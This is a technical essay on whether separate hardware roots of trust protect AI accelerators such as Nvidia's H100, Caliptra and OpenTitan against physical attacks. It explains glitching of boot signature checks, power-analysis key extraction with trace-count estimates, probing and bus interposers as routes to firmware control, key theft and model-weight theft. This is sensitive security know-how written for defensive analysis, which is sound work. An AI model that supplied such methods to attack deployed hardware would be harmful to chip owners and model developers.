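# Do physically separated hardware roots of trust protect AI accelerators against physical attacks?

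## What a physically separated root of trust is and what it is meant to protect

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computing device that the rest of the device relies on but cannot check. In an AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run large neural networks, it is a small block of circuitry. This block checks the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) at start-up, holds the chip's secret keys, and signs statements about the chip's identity and state. Designers often give it its own processor and memory and separate it from the logic that does the calculating, either on the same piece of silicon or in its own chip. This separation keeps hostile software away from the keys. Whether it also helps against someone who has physical possession of the hardware depends on the attack, the target and the attacker.

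Someone who has a data-centre accelerator in a server they can open and switch on may want to run firmware that the manufacturer has not approved, perhaps to remove a limit on what the chip will do. They may want to copy the chip's identity key so that another machine can impersonate it. Or they may want to steal the weights of the model in its memory, which are the billions of numbers produced by training that cost the developer a great deal of money. Each aim involves attacking a different part of the hardware, and the root of trust protects against some of these attacks more than others.

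### Boot, keys and attestation

NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software that perform specific, critical security functions. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security dictionary, gives the stricter wording of the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, which says the component must always behave as expected because its misbehavior cannot be detected. If an attacker corrupts an ordinary program, a deeper layer may detect it, but there is no layer beneath the root of trust to do the same.

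Secure boot starts at power-on with code in a boot ROM, a memory whose contents nobody can change after manufacture. Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.1* (2023) requires this memory to be on the chip. The boot code fetches the next stage of firmware, often from flash memory outside the chip, and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. It also compares the version number with a stored minimum, so that an old release with a known vulnerability is rejected even if its signature is genuine. If both checks pass, the boot code hands over control to that stage, which checks the next one in the same way. The security of this chain depends on a few yes-or-no decisions just after power-up, which is why many physical attacks target that period.

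The root of trust derives working keys from a secret that the manufacturer writes into one-time-programmable memory or that the chip generates itself. It uses these keys on behalf of other software, which can request a signature but never sees the key. Arm calls a storage location "isolated" if only the root of trust and its services can access it, and "shielded" if it also resists tampering, for example with countermeasures against power analysis or supply glitches. A design can therefore meet the definition of "isolated" without protecting its keys from an attacker who measures the chip's power use with an oscilloscope.

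The third function is attestation. During boot the root of trust records a digest, or "measurement", of each piece of firmware and of the security settings, and then signs the list. A remote party checks the signature, compares the measurements with known good values and decides whether to trust the machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending the most advanced AI models against hostile states, calls for whoever supplies sensitive data to make this check before sending any. It also calls for accelerators to authenticate one another directly, without help from the host computer. Anyone who copies the signing key can defeat the check, because they can sign any list of measurements on any hardware and make it look like a healthy accelerator running approved firmware.

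### Degrees of separation

In the mildest form of separation, the root of trust is on the same die as the compute logic but has its own processor and memory. Other parts of the chip can reach it only through a narrow interface. It still shares a power supply with the compute logic, may share a clock, and sits a few millimetres from circuits that an attacker may be able to program.

A designer can also give the block its own power regulation and clock source. Disturbing the main supply or clock then affects the block less directly, and the block's own current is harder to pick out on the main supply line. The block still shares a die and a package with the rest of the chip, so heat, light and electromagnetic fields pass freely between them.

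The next option is to put the root of trust on a separate die inside the same package, where a probe on the circuit board cannot touch the connections between the dies. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey from MIT and Boston University, notes that stacking memory in the accelerator's package puts the memory bus out of a snooper's reach, and that some threat models for graphics processors therefore treat such memory as if it were on the chip. The same reasoning should apply to a root of trust on its own die, but only against an attacker who does not open the package.

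An external root of trust, in its own chip on the board, shares no silicon with the accelerator but communicates with it over exposed wiring. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, a physical attacker with reasonable skill can get past a separate chip's detection functions by placing an interposer on the link to the firmware memory, whereas a block embedded in the main chip sets "a much higher detection bar". Arm's designers see the same trade-off. Components on one die are physically inseparable, but messages between separate dies may need cryptographic protection against reading, alteration and replay, and the system has to fail safely if somebody swaps one of the parts.

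These four arrangements therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking from least to most safe. Arm also notes that off-chip cryptographic hardware may offer stronger physical protection than on-chip hardware. This is consistent with CHIPS Alliance's view, because Arm is referring to the keys inside the separate chip, while CHIPS Alliance is referring to the wires that lead to it. A separate chip can protect the keys and still leave the wires exposed.

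### Two meanings of "isolated"

Much confusion on this subject comes from the word "isolation", which can mean two things. *Logical* isolation means that other logic has no access path to the root of trust, so no instruction running on the accelerator's main cores can read the root of trust's memory or change its state. *Physical* isolation means that the root of trust and the accelerator share no power supply, silicon or wiring. Physical isolation comes in degrees, since even two chips on one board usually share a ground and draw on the same power source.

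Technical documents use "isolated" for both physical and logical separation. BSI, Germany's federal information-security office, describes a secure subsystem within a larger chip as isolated from its neighbours by "physical and/or logical isolation mechanisms", so a purely logical barrier would qualify. This wording comes from BSI's description of a protection profile, a list of requirements against which laboratories certify products. Version 1.8 of the profile is Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023). DSC iTC, a working group that drafts a similar profile for dedicated security components, calls these components isolated when they are built into a larger chip and share its package. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "isolated root of trust" in a data sheet whether the vendor claims any protection against physical probing.

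The clearest evidence that physical separation and resistance to physical attack are different properties comes from mobile phones. Android's *Keys and Credentials*, part of the compatibility rules for phone makers, covers StrongBox, the strictest of Android's key stores. StrongBox must have a processor that shares no cache, working memory or other core resources with the phone's main processor, and a clock that the main processor cannot manipulate. Two further rules require resistance to physical penetration and glitching, and resistance to side channels. Those rules would be redundant if a separate processor already provided that resistance. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) still describes StrongBox as relying on a certified, tamper-resistant secure element. *2021: A Titan M Odyssey*, a study of the security chip in Google's phones, makes the same distinction.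 Physical separation from the main processor counters Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown, which are software attacks that exploit shared memory or processor hardware. The tamper-resistant circuitry improves side-channel resistance.

### How people attack the hardware

In a side-channel attack, the device runs normally and the attacker only takes measurements. The *Lightweight Threat Model* from OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust project, lists execution time, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation as the quantities that reveal secrets. Power and radiation leak information because the current a circuit draws varies slightly with the data it handles. To measure them, the attacker needs access to the supply line or a small antenna near the package, an oscilloscope, and usually a way to make the chip repeat the secret operation many times, so that statistics can separate the signal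 from the noise. The attacker often doesn't need to open the package, and can sometimes work remotely. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read power through a software monitoring interface. They add that accelerators do so much arithmetic in parallel that an observer often gets only coarse aggregate patterns. This gives some protection to the weights in the compute cores, but less to a small security processor that computes a signature one step at a time.

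In fault injection, the attacker actively pushes the chip outside its specified operating conditions for an instant, causing an error such as a skipped instruction or a flipped bit in memory. If the skipped instruction is the one that rejects a bad signature, unapproved firmware starts with full privileges. Disturbing the supply voltage or clock requires modest electronics and access to the board. Using an electromagnetic pulse requires placing a coil close above the chip. A laser can be aimed much more precisely, but the attacker generally has to expose the silicon first. Most attempts fail or crash the device, so the attacker must be able to restart it and try again, often automatically and for a long time.

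In a probing attack, the attacker removes the chip's package and sometimes layers of the chip itself, then reads or alters signals with needles, a focused ion beam, an electron microscope or light. This can reveal keys in fuses, data on internal buses, or the layout of the whole circuit. It requires a well-equipped laboratory and expert staff, and often destroys several chips. CHIPS Alliance reserves chip-invasive tools for the highest of its three levels of attacker skill, and declares attacks that require removing the package lid out of scope.

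Tapping the wires on the board, with an interposer or otherwise, is simpler than any of these because the attacker doesn't have to reach inside a chip or disturb its operation. How much the attacker learns depends on what crosses the wires unencrypted.

### What there is to take, and who would take it

| Asset | Where it sits | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware integrity | Boot ROM, the signature check, the settings in fuses | Control of the code that runs |
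| Device identity | Secret in one-time-programmable memory and the keys derived from it | False attestations in the chip's name |
| Usage limits | Fuses, firmware, debug settings | Functions that the maker or a regulator has closed off |
| Model weights | Accelerator memory, compute cores, links between chips | A working copy of the model |
| Data in use | The same places as the weights | Users' inputs, training data, outputs |

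Usage limits include the caps manufacturers already set on some products. Several AI governance proposals would add others, such as a licence that expires or a limit on how many chips may work together.

The root of trust protects firmware, identity and usage limits directly, but it protects the model's weights only indirectly. It can store the key that decrypts them and withhold that key from a machine that runs the wrong firmware. Once the machine is working, however, the weights are in the compute cores and memory, outside the separated block, where even a well-separated root of trust cannot protect them without other safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection on the cores and the accelerator's memory because data exists there unencrypted during computation.

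Attackers differ in their access to the hardware, their time and their resources. A thief has unlimited time with one or a few machines, but a card normally loses the contents of its working memory when it loses power. An owner can buy many identical chips and destroy some in practice runs. The attackers OpenTitan considers include a malicious owner who studies one device to build an attack that works on others. A dishonest data-centre operator has running machines with another company's model inside, but must keep them running and passing attestation during the attack. A state can do all of this with better laboratories. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an adversary with about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

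Security engineers grade such attackers with a method from smart-card evaluation. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, for an open platform root of trust, uses four scales: the type of access, the attacker's proficiency, their knowledge of the target, and their equipment (none, standard, specialised or custom-made). A designer then specifies which of these attackers the product must withstand. This specification is the threat model, and it varies widely. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* assumes an adversary with direct physical access. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

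### When separation counts as a help

No hardware withstands every attacker, so the useful test is comparative. Separation helps meaningfully if it makes a given asset harder for a given attacker to reach, whether the attack then takes more equipment, skill or time, ruins more chips, or carries a greater risk of discovery.

The benefit of physical separation has to be judged against a chip that performs the same functions without it. If a separate security chip resists glitching because its maker added voltage sensors, the resistance comes from the sensors, which might also have worked on the main die. Real products rarely allow the effects of separation and hardening to be fully distinguished, because manufacturers that separate the security block also tend to harden it.

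The cost of an attack also depends on the cheapest route to what the attacker wants. If a separated block makes an identity key ten times more expensive to extract, it helps against a thief who wants that key, but it doesn't raise the cost for an operator who wants the weights and can get them from memory or from a link.

The first successful attack can cost much more than the hundredth. CHIPS Alliance's design obscures each chip's secret with a key shared by the whole class of chip. An attacker has to recover that key only once, but must still extract each chip's own secret. An owner with ten thousand accelerators can spread the cost of the research over all of them, unlike a thief who has only one.

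## Design documents: how the separated blocks on AI accelerators work

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from its Hopper generation, can have two roots of trust: a separate chip on the circuit board and a block on the accelerator's die. They are the starting point for Nvidia's confidential computing, a trusted execution environment that shields a customer's code and data from whoever runs the server.

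The firmware on these blocks is closed, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the boot process from white papers, talks, patents and forum replies. Gu, Valdez and colleagues also intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's driver software and an H100 for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). The sources largely agree on the order in which the parts start but disagree about which part signs the attestation report.

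### From power-on to running firmware

The external chip, Microchip's CEC1736 controller, starts first. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a respondent said the chip controls the board's flash memory and updates to it, and reads and authenticates its contents. The respondent, whom Gu and colleagues identify as an Nvidia engineer, added that the chip can attest to itself and to the flash over a management link. The respondent listed the chip as "if present", so some boards may not have it.

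The next component is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the accelerator's die that starts from its own boot ROM and runs independently of the server's CPU. It checks its firmware again after the external chip has approved it. The engineer called the firmware "doubly authenticated".

The firmware loaded after that comes from the server. The GPU System Processor (GSP) starts next, and it initialises the accelerator and manages its resources. Nvidia usually ships the GSP's firmware with the driver, which places it in ordinary system memory, where a hostile host could change it. This firmware consists of a small loader and a much larger resource manager. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends the FSP a message containing the loader's address and hash, a signature and a public key.

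According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the loader out of system memory and verifies its signature. The loader then reserves memory on the GPU, copies the resource manager there, validates it and starts it. Without the copying, the host could swap an image in shared memory after the check and before its use.

The public key in the driver's message is not enough to authenticate the firmware, because an attacker could sign hostile firmware with their own key and send both. The FSP must therefore compare the key with a value that the chip already holds. The kernel documentation does not describe this step, but Nvidia's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states the intended result, which is that only firmware signed by Nvidia can run.

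SEC2, another small processor on the same die, starts last. In confidential mode it decrypts incoming data, verifies signed commands and wipes memory that a customer has finished with. According to the engineer's reply, it starts after the GSP, but Gu and colleagues could not observe the handover, which happens inside the GPU.

Nvidia changed this chain over several generations. Nertney says the V100 introduced firmware authentication, the T4 added firmware encryption, and Ampere added the external chip, which checked whether Nvidia had revoked a firmware version. On Ampere, the on-die chain began in SEC2's boot ROM, and the driver had to extract code from the card's firmware and guide several start-up stages. On Hopper, the driver exchanges a single message with the FSP. Shortening the chain leaves an attacker fewer checks to disturb but makes each remaining check more important.

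### The signing key and the report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy of the private key. An attacker therefore can't steal a database of private keys from Nvidia, and has to extract each one from its chip.

The identity key does not sign reports. At each full reset, the chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. In outline:

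attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The function f always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the resulting key stays the same after every reset unless the firmware changes. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Someone who steals the attestation key can impersonate that chip running that firmware. The identity key is more useful to a thief, because it lets them certify any attestation key, even after a firmware update, until Nvidia revokes the chip's certificate.

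This way of deriving keys follows a scheme called DICE. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a fuller version for BlueField-3, a network processor. At boot, the chip creates two certificates with DICE data. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The key for the last certificate signs the measurements.

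An H100 attestation report has 64 measurement records. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, lists what they cover: the fuses that enable debugging or revoke old firmware, the signatures of the firmware from the card's flash and from the driver, and the state of the firewalls that block access from the host. The chip collects the measurements in dedicated registers that firmware can extend. In attestation hardware, extending a register normally means hashing each new value together with the old one, so that later code cannot erase an earlier entry.

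The verifier, a program on the customer's side, sends a fresh random number with each request so that nobody can replay an old report. It then checks five certificates, from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root. Three come from the driver, which an attacker might control, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It also checks with Nvidia whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. If every check passes, the customer can allow programs to run.

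The customer also relies on the driver, which the report does not cover. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on the developer forum, the GPU signs measurements of the firmware that the driver loads, but does not check the driver itself. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's own attestation.

Sources disagree about which component signs. The forum engineer says the GSP does, in a dedicated partition of its firmware. Gu and colleagues read Nvidia's patents as assigning the task to SEC2 and giving only SEC2 access to the identity key, but they take the 2023 talk to mean that the FSP signs. The forum reply is the most specific source and describes the actual product, whereas a patent may describe designs that nobody builds. The reply also fits the certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted, in which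 the device identity belongs to the GSP's boot ROM. The GSP is therefore the most likely signer on Hopper.

Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of processor makes no difference to security, because all these processors are inside the trusted boundary. This is right for software attacks, but an attacker with a probe or a glitching tool needs to know which processor handles the key, when it does so and what else runs there. The GSP runs a lot of firmware and constantly communicates with the driver, so more code runs alongside a key in its memory than alongside a key in a processor that only signs.

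### What remains when one stage fails

If an attacker gets past the external chip and writes altered firmware to the flash, the firmware should still fail to start, because its signature is checked by the FSP's boot ROM, which can't be rewritten. An attacker who replaces the external chip is in a similar position. An old Nvidia release with a known flaw is more of a problem, because its signature is genuine. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list firmware revocation among Hopper's features and say the measurements include the revocation fuses. The accelerator should therefore reject such a release, or at least reveal the chip's revocation settings to a verifier.

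If the external chip works properly but a well-timed glitch makes the FSP accept bad firmware, the attacker still has to deliver that firmware. The external chip has already approved the flash contents, so the attacker would also have to defeat that chip or interfere with the data on its way to the accelerator. Physical separation helps here because two pieces of silicon with different boot code have to fail during the same start-up.

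This second check covers only the firmware in the flash that the external chip guards. The FSP receives the GSP's loader from the server's memory instead. If a glitch makes the FSP accept a malicious loader, the documented boot sequence has no second signature check to stop it.

The remaining safeguard is attestation. The hostile loader should produce a different measurement and a different attestation key, which the verifier would detect. This works only if uncompromised code or fixed hardware takes the measurement before the hostile code gains control. If the hostile code runs first, it may be able to supply the values for genuine firmware. Attestation also does not stop owners from running unapproved firmware on their own machines, because nobody asks for a report.

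A failure in the GSP after start-up is worse. The GSP and the driver agree on a master secret and derive from it all 44 keys that protect traffic between the CPU and the GPU. An attacker who controls the GSP could presumably work out the keys that SEC2 uses, so SEC2's checks would no longer protect the customer. The attacker could also misuse the attestation key, if the GSP is the signer.

### Blackwell and Rubin

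According to the Linux kernel documentation, Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has the same basic boot flow: the FSP checks the loader, the loader starts the resource manager, and SEC2 plays no part. But Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's driver code that from Blackwell onwards SEC2 can also start the GSP, by a process much like the FSP's.

These accounts are compatible if Blackwell supports two routes. The kernel documentation describes the nova-core driver and warns that its details may change, while Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's own driver. If both routes exist, an attacker can choose the weaker one, and a security review has to cover both.

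The best-documented change in Blackwell is that it encrypts the links between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that in an eight-GPU Hopper system these links carry unencrypted data even in the protected mode. Encryption protects the weights and users' data from someone who taps the links, but it does not affect how well the root of trust resists a physical attack.

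NVIDIA has also added external roots of trust to other parts of its large systems. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the tray that connects the GPUs in a Blackwell-based GB200 system. The management controller, a programmable logic chip, the tray's CPU firmware and the network switches each have their own external root of trust. Each component has two flash memories for its firmware, and its root of trust attests to the contents of both. For Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the full rack. This widens the protected area but reveals little about the boot chain inside each GPU.

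### What Nvidia promises about physical attacks

Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" within the scope of confidential mode and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside it. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer on a bus, such as the PCIe link between CPU and GPU or the CPU's memory bus, and they require that it not leak data or code. This scope is broader than Thiergart and colleagues described when they wrote that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks. Nvidia depends on Intel or AMD for part of this protection, because they provide the encryption of the CPU's memory.

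Gu and colleagues take "sophisticated" to include removing the package and probing the connections inside it. In an earlier version of their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), they note that because of this exclusion, the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package and relies on firewalls to control access to it. They call an attack on that memory highly impractical, and in the later paper they explain that it would probably destroy the silicon. This argument is stronger for a customer's data in a working GPU than for an identity key in fuses, because the key remains there without power and an owner can practise reading such keys on spare chips.

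Glitching and power measurement, which often leave the package intact, fall between the two groups. Nertney and Mandakolathur's passage on side-channel attacks covers remote management access, debug ports and performance counters, all of which confidential mode restricts or disables. None of these involves measuring the chip with an antenna or an oscilloscope. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list "Hardware Fault Injection Counter Measures" among Hopper's security features without further detail. The entry is evidence that Nvidia considered glitching, but a buyer can't learn from it which blocks are protected or how much disturbance they withstand.

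Confidential mode is also optional. Nertney explains that the server's operator can switch it on or off, and that each change requires a reset. The attestation report records the setting, so the operator cannot hide it from a customer who checks. An owner attacking their own card can leave the mode off and face secure boot without the extra restrictions on debugging.

### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open on-die root of trust, in 2022. CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's hardware description, boot ROM and firmware. The block has its own processor, memory and cryptographic engines.

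The chip maker encrypts each chip's secret with the key shared by a whole class of chips and stores the encrypted secret in fuses. At start-up, a small hardware engine decrypts the secret and writes it directly into a key vault. Caliptra's processor can tell a cryptographic engine to use the key in a given vault slot, but the processor cannot read the key. Hostile firmware could therefore misuse a key while running but could not extract it.

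Caliptra also uses DICE, with more steps than Nvidia describes for the H100. The boot ROM first derives an identity from the chip's secret, and the manufacturer certifies that identity. The ROM then mixes in a second secret, which the owner can add after delivery, to produce a local identity. Someone who copied the first secret at the factory cannot calculate the local identity, because the second secret did not yet exist. The ROM next mixes in a hash of the first replaceable firmware, and that firmware mixes in a hash of the code that follows, with each identity certifying the next.

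One of the two Caliptra protections that deal directly with physical attacks is in its elliptic-curve engine, which makes signatures. The engine combines the secret number with fresh random values before each calculation, so its power use varies even when the chip signs the same message twice. This makes it harder for an attacker to average out the noise. Laboratory measurements are needed to show how well this works in practice.

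The other protection is in the boot code, which keeps counters as it moves from one function to the next and compares them with their expected values. If a glitch skips a step, the counters no longer match and the code stops. To avoid this, an attacker would also need a second well-timed glitch to skip the comparison.

CHIPS Alliance's threat model does not cover attacks beneath the package lid, and Caliptra is a purely digital design. The company that uses it supplies the fuses, power, clock and any voltage or glitch sensors, so two products with Caliptra may differ widely in their resistance to the same attack.

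### OpenTitan

OpenTitan's developers designed Earl Grey, a complete security chip, and later adapted its blocks into Darjeeling, a version for use inside a larger chip. Their threat model includes an attacker who has the device in hand, so it is closer to a smart card's than Nvidia's is.

The chip's root key is in one-time-programmable memory as two random-looking shares. This is the basic idea of masking. To protect a secret bit *x*, the hardware chooses a random bit *r* and works with two values:

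*x*₁ = *r* and *x*₂ = *x* ⊕ *r*

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Each share on its own is random, so a measurement that reflects only one share reveals nothing about *x*. The attacker has to combine information about both, and noise in each measurement makes this much harder. The circuit must never accidentally combine the shares, even for an instant.

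A dedicated key manager feeds the two shares into a masked hash engine, together with the device's identifier, a digest of the boot ROM and the chip's life-cycle state, which records whether the chip is in testing, in normal use or back at the factory for repair. Someone who switches a chip from normal use to a test mode therefore gets different keys from the ones that protect the owner's data. Software can advance the key manager to its next stage but can't move it back until the chip resets.

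Much of the rest of the design defends against faults. A second copy of the main processor repeats the work of the first a few clock cycles later, and hardware compares the results. A brief glitch hits the two copies at different points in the program, so it is unlikely to cause the same error in both. Important yes-or-no signals use several wires instead of one. In a common four-bit version, 0110 stands for "true" and 1001 for "false". A fault has to flip all four bits to change one into the other, and any other pattern counts as an error.

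Analogue sensors watch for abnormal voltage and other signs of interference. These sensors and the digital checks report to an alert handler over paired wires. The handler regularly tests each connection, so an attacker who cuts a wire or forces it to a fixed value should trigger an alarm. The response can escalate from warning the processor to disabling access to secrets, and then to a reset. Hardware carries out the later steps because the processor may not behave as designed after a successful fault.

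The discrete and integrated versions differ in what the alarm system can detect and control. A discrete chip has its own package and supply pins, and its maker can tune the sensors for them. Inside an accelerator, the same digital blocks depend on the power network of a much larger chip, and the sensors must distinguish attacks from the sharp changes in current that heavy computation causes. If the threshold is too sensitive, the alarm system would reset an expensive machine while it is working.

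### Google's TPUs and AMD's Instinct accelerators

Google uses its own security chip, Titan, on its servers and peripherals to verify firmware at start-up. AMD's Instinct accelerators instead have a Platform Security Processor, a separate block on the accelerator die that validates and loads the firmware for the other blocks.

These facts establish little about physical resistance, because a separate processor may lack masking or glitch sensors. Both companies helped found the Caliptra project, but that is not evidence that any particular TPU or Instinct chip contains the Caliptra block. A buyer who needs protection from someone with physical possession of the chip would have to ask for the design details and test results of the exact model.

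### Which protections need separation

Some protections in these designs require a separate root of trust, and most of those guard against hostile software or altered firmware. The others would also work in a security function that shared a processor with the rest of the chip, though separation can make them cheaper or easier to build.

| Countermeasure | What it resists | Described for | Does it depend on separation? |
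|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses that only one block can read | Software that tries to read the key | H100, Caliptra, OpenTitan | Yes |
| Key vault or key manager that hides keys from software | Theft of keys by hostile firmware | Caliptra, OpenTitan | Yes |
| External chip that owns and checks the flash | Altered firmware; a single fault in the FSP | H100 boards that have the chip | Yes |
| Signature checks and revocation | Unapproved or outdated firmware | H100, Caliptra, OpenTitan | No |
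| Keys derived from firmware measurements | False claims about which firmware is running | H100, Caliptra | No |
| Masked or blinded cryptography | Power and electromagnetic analysis | Caliptra, OpenTitan | No |
| Duplicate processor | Faults in calculation | OpenTitan | No, but a small processor is cheaper to duplicate |
| Redundant encoding and control-flow counters | Flipped bits and skipped steps | Caliptra, OpenTitan | No |
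| Voltage and glitch sensors | Fault injection | OpenTitan | No, but a quiet power supply makes them easier to tune |
| Hardware alarm response | Continued operation after a fault | OpenTitan | Partly: the alarm must survive the fault |
| Memory wipe before reuse | Recovery of leftover data after a reset | H100 | No |

The external chip is the only entry in the table where separation by itself makes a glitch attack harder, and it protects only part of the boot chain. Separation also makes hardening more practical, an indirect benefit that the table leaves out. Duplicating a whole accelerator's logic or masking all its arithmetic would be far too expensive, but a designer can do both in a block that takes up a tiny fraction of the die. This benefit depends on the manufacturer paying to add those protections.

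### From documents to silicon

A design document describes what the manufacturer intended, and the actual chip can differ from it in several ways. The software that turns a hardware description into a physical layout is designed to remove redundant logic. Defences against faults consist largely of redundant logic, so designers have to mark those circuits to be kept. Masking, which splits a secret value into random shares, can also fail at this stage. Two shares that are separate in the design may run on neighbouring wires and affect each other, or may be combined for less than a nanosecond because one signal arrives late. The specification would not show either problem.

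Open designs reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. Anyone can look for mistakes in the digital code of Caliptra and OpenTitan by reading it or testing it in simulation. But the behaviour of the analogue sensors depends on the manufacturing process and on the thresholds set for each product. Customers also have no simple way to confirm that the block inside a finished accelerator matches the published code.

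Because Nvidia's design is closed, outsiders can test the chip only through its external interfaces. Gu and colleagues tested a feature that hides the GPU's control registers from the host in confidential mode. They read the whole 16-megabyte register space in steps of four bytes. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 locations, about 0.02%, still gave a value. The barrier works much as Nvidia describes it, although the researchers could not determine what those 1,042 locations do.

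Gu and colleagues also found that traffic between the driver and the GSP was not fully encrypted, although Nertney's white paper states that every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be. The contents of commands were encrypted, but most of the information for managing the message queue was readable. A hostile host could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The researchers found this by reading the server's shared memory, without touching the GPU, but finding out whether the fault-injection countermeasures on Nvidia's feature list work requires attacking the chip.

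## Theory: which physical attacks separation can make harder

Knowing how a physical attack works is enough to predict, without testing a chip, whether separating the root of trust should make the attack harder. The predictions depend mostly on how clearly a secret shows up in a measurement and how often a disturbance has the effect the attacker wants. The correlations, success rates and boot times in the calculations below are illustrative and were not measured on an accelerator.

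### How many measurements an attacker needs

An attacker who measures a chip's power use records a trace, a curve of the current over time, for each run of the operation that uses the secret key. In correlation power analysis, the attacker then guesses a small part of the key, often one byte, which has only 256 possible values. For each guess, the attacker calculates how many bits of some intermediate result would be 1 in each run, because the current depends slightly on that number. Only the predictions from the right guess rise and fall with the measured current, so the attacker keeps the best match and moves on to the next byte.

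The strength of the match is the correlation *r*, which is 0 if the predictions have nothing to do with the current and 1 if they follow it perfectly. Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, showed how designers could use such statistics to calculate a chip's resistance during the design process, before anyone manufactures it. The standard estimate of the number of traces is:

*n* = 3 + 8 (*z* / ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)))²

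Here *z* sets the confidence the attacker wants, and 3.719 corresponds to 99.99%. The formula compares the right guess, with correlation *r*, to a wrong guess with correlation zero. Statisticians convert a correlation measured on *n* samples into ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a variance of about 1/(*n* − 3). The difference between two such values has twice that variance. Setting the difference equal to *z* of its standard deviations and solving for *n* gives the formula.

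For a small correlation *r*, the number of traces needed is close to 28/*r*², so a correlation ten times weaker requires a hundred times as many traces. The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* also gives a rule of thumb for this estimate.

| Correlation *r* | Traces needed | Time at 1,000 traces a second | Time at one trace per 4-second boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 3 seconds | 3 hours |
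| 0.01 | about 277,000 | 5 minutes | 13 days |
| 0.0001 | about 2.8 billion | 32 days | 350 years |

The time columns differ so much because a root of trust uses some keys far more often than others. Anyone who can request attestation reports can make the chip sign repeatedly. But an H100 mixes its fused secret into the attestation key only at a full reset, so an attacker who wants that secret has to restart the chip for each trace. The inputs to that calculation also stay the same unless the firmware changes. Repeating it with the same inputs only averages out noise, and the attacker needs varied inputs to tell guesses at the secret apart. A designer can limit the use of a key in this way without physically separating the root of trust.

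The estimate does not apply to simple power analysis, in which the attacker reads the secret directly from the shape of one or a few power traces. A circuit whose trace looks visibly different for a 0 and a 1 can leak the secret in the first measurement, regardless of where the circuit is located.

### Noise from the rest of the chip

*Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) divides a chip's power use into a part that depends on the secret, switching noise from unrelated transistors, electronic noise and a constant. Its example of switching noise is another processor core doing irrelevant tasks, which is the situation of an on-die root of trust next to busy compute cores. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the useful part divided by the variance of the noise, and it reduces the correlation as follows:

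*r* = *r*₀ / √(1 + 1/SNR)

where *r*₀ is the correlation the attacker would get without noise.

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) applies this ratio to the arithmetic units of an AI accelerator. The attacker wants the weight in one unit, and all the other units running at the same time add noise. If *N* units contribute equally and independently, the ratio is 1/(*N* − 1) and the correlation is at most 1/√*N*. This limit is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000, so the number of traces the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of units.

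That work relies on a model in which the same formula generates both the attacker's predictions and the power traces, so the correlation for a single unit is 1. A real attacker would start with a lower correlation. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) reports a similar pattern from another simulation. As random noise increased, the correct weight became indistinguishable from the other candidates, but collecting more traces raised the chance of success again. Both simulations concern model weights, so their numbers are of little use for estimating attacks on signing keys. However, the relation between noise and the number of traces needed is the same for weights and keys.

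Noise makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Kocher (2011), one of the discoverers of differential power analysis, writes that researchers have attacked hundreds of devices, including complex ones with noisy measurements and unpredictable parallel activity.

### Which way separation moves the correlation

Moving the root of trust to an external chip probably increases the correlation. The external chip has its own supply pins and little unrelated activity, so an attacker can get a fairly clean signal by measuring the current into those pins. If moving an unprotected circuit off the die raised *r* from 0.01 to 0.1, the attacker would need a hundredth of the traces. The external chip would need extra countermeasures to make the attack require as many traces as it did on the die.

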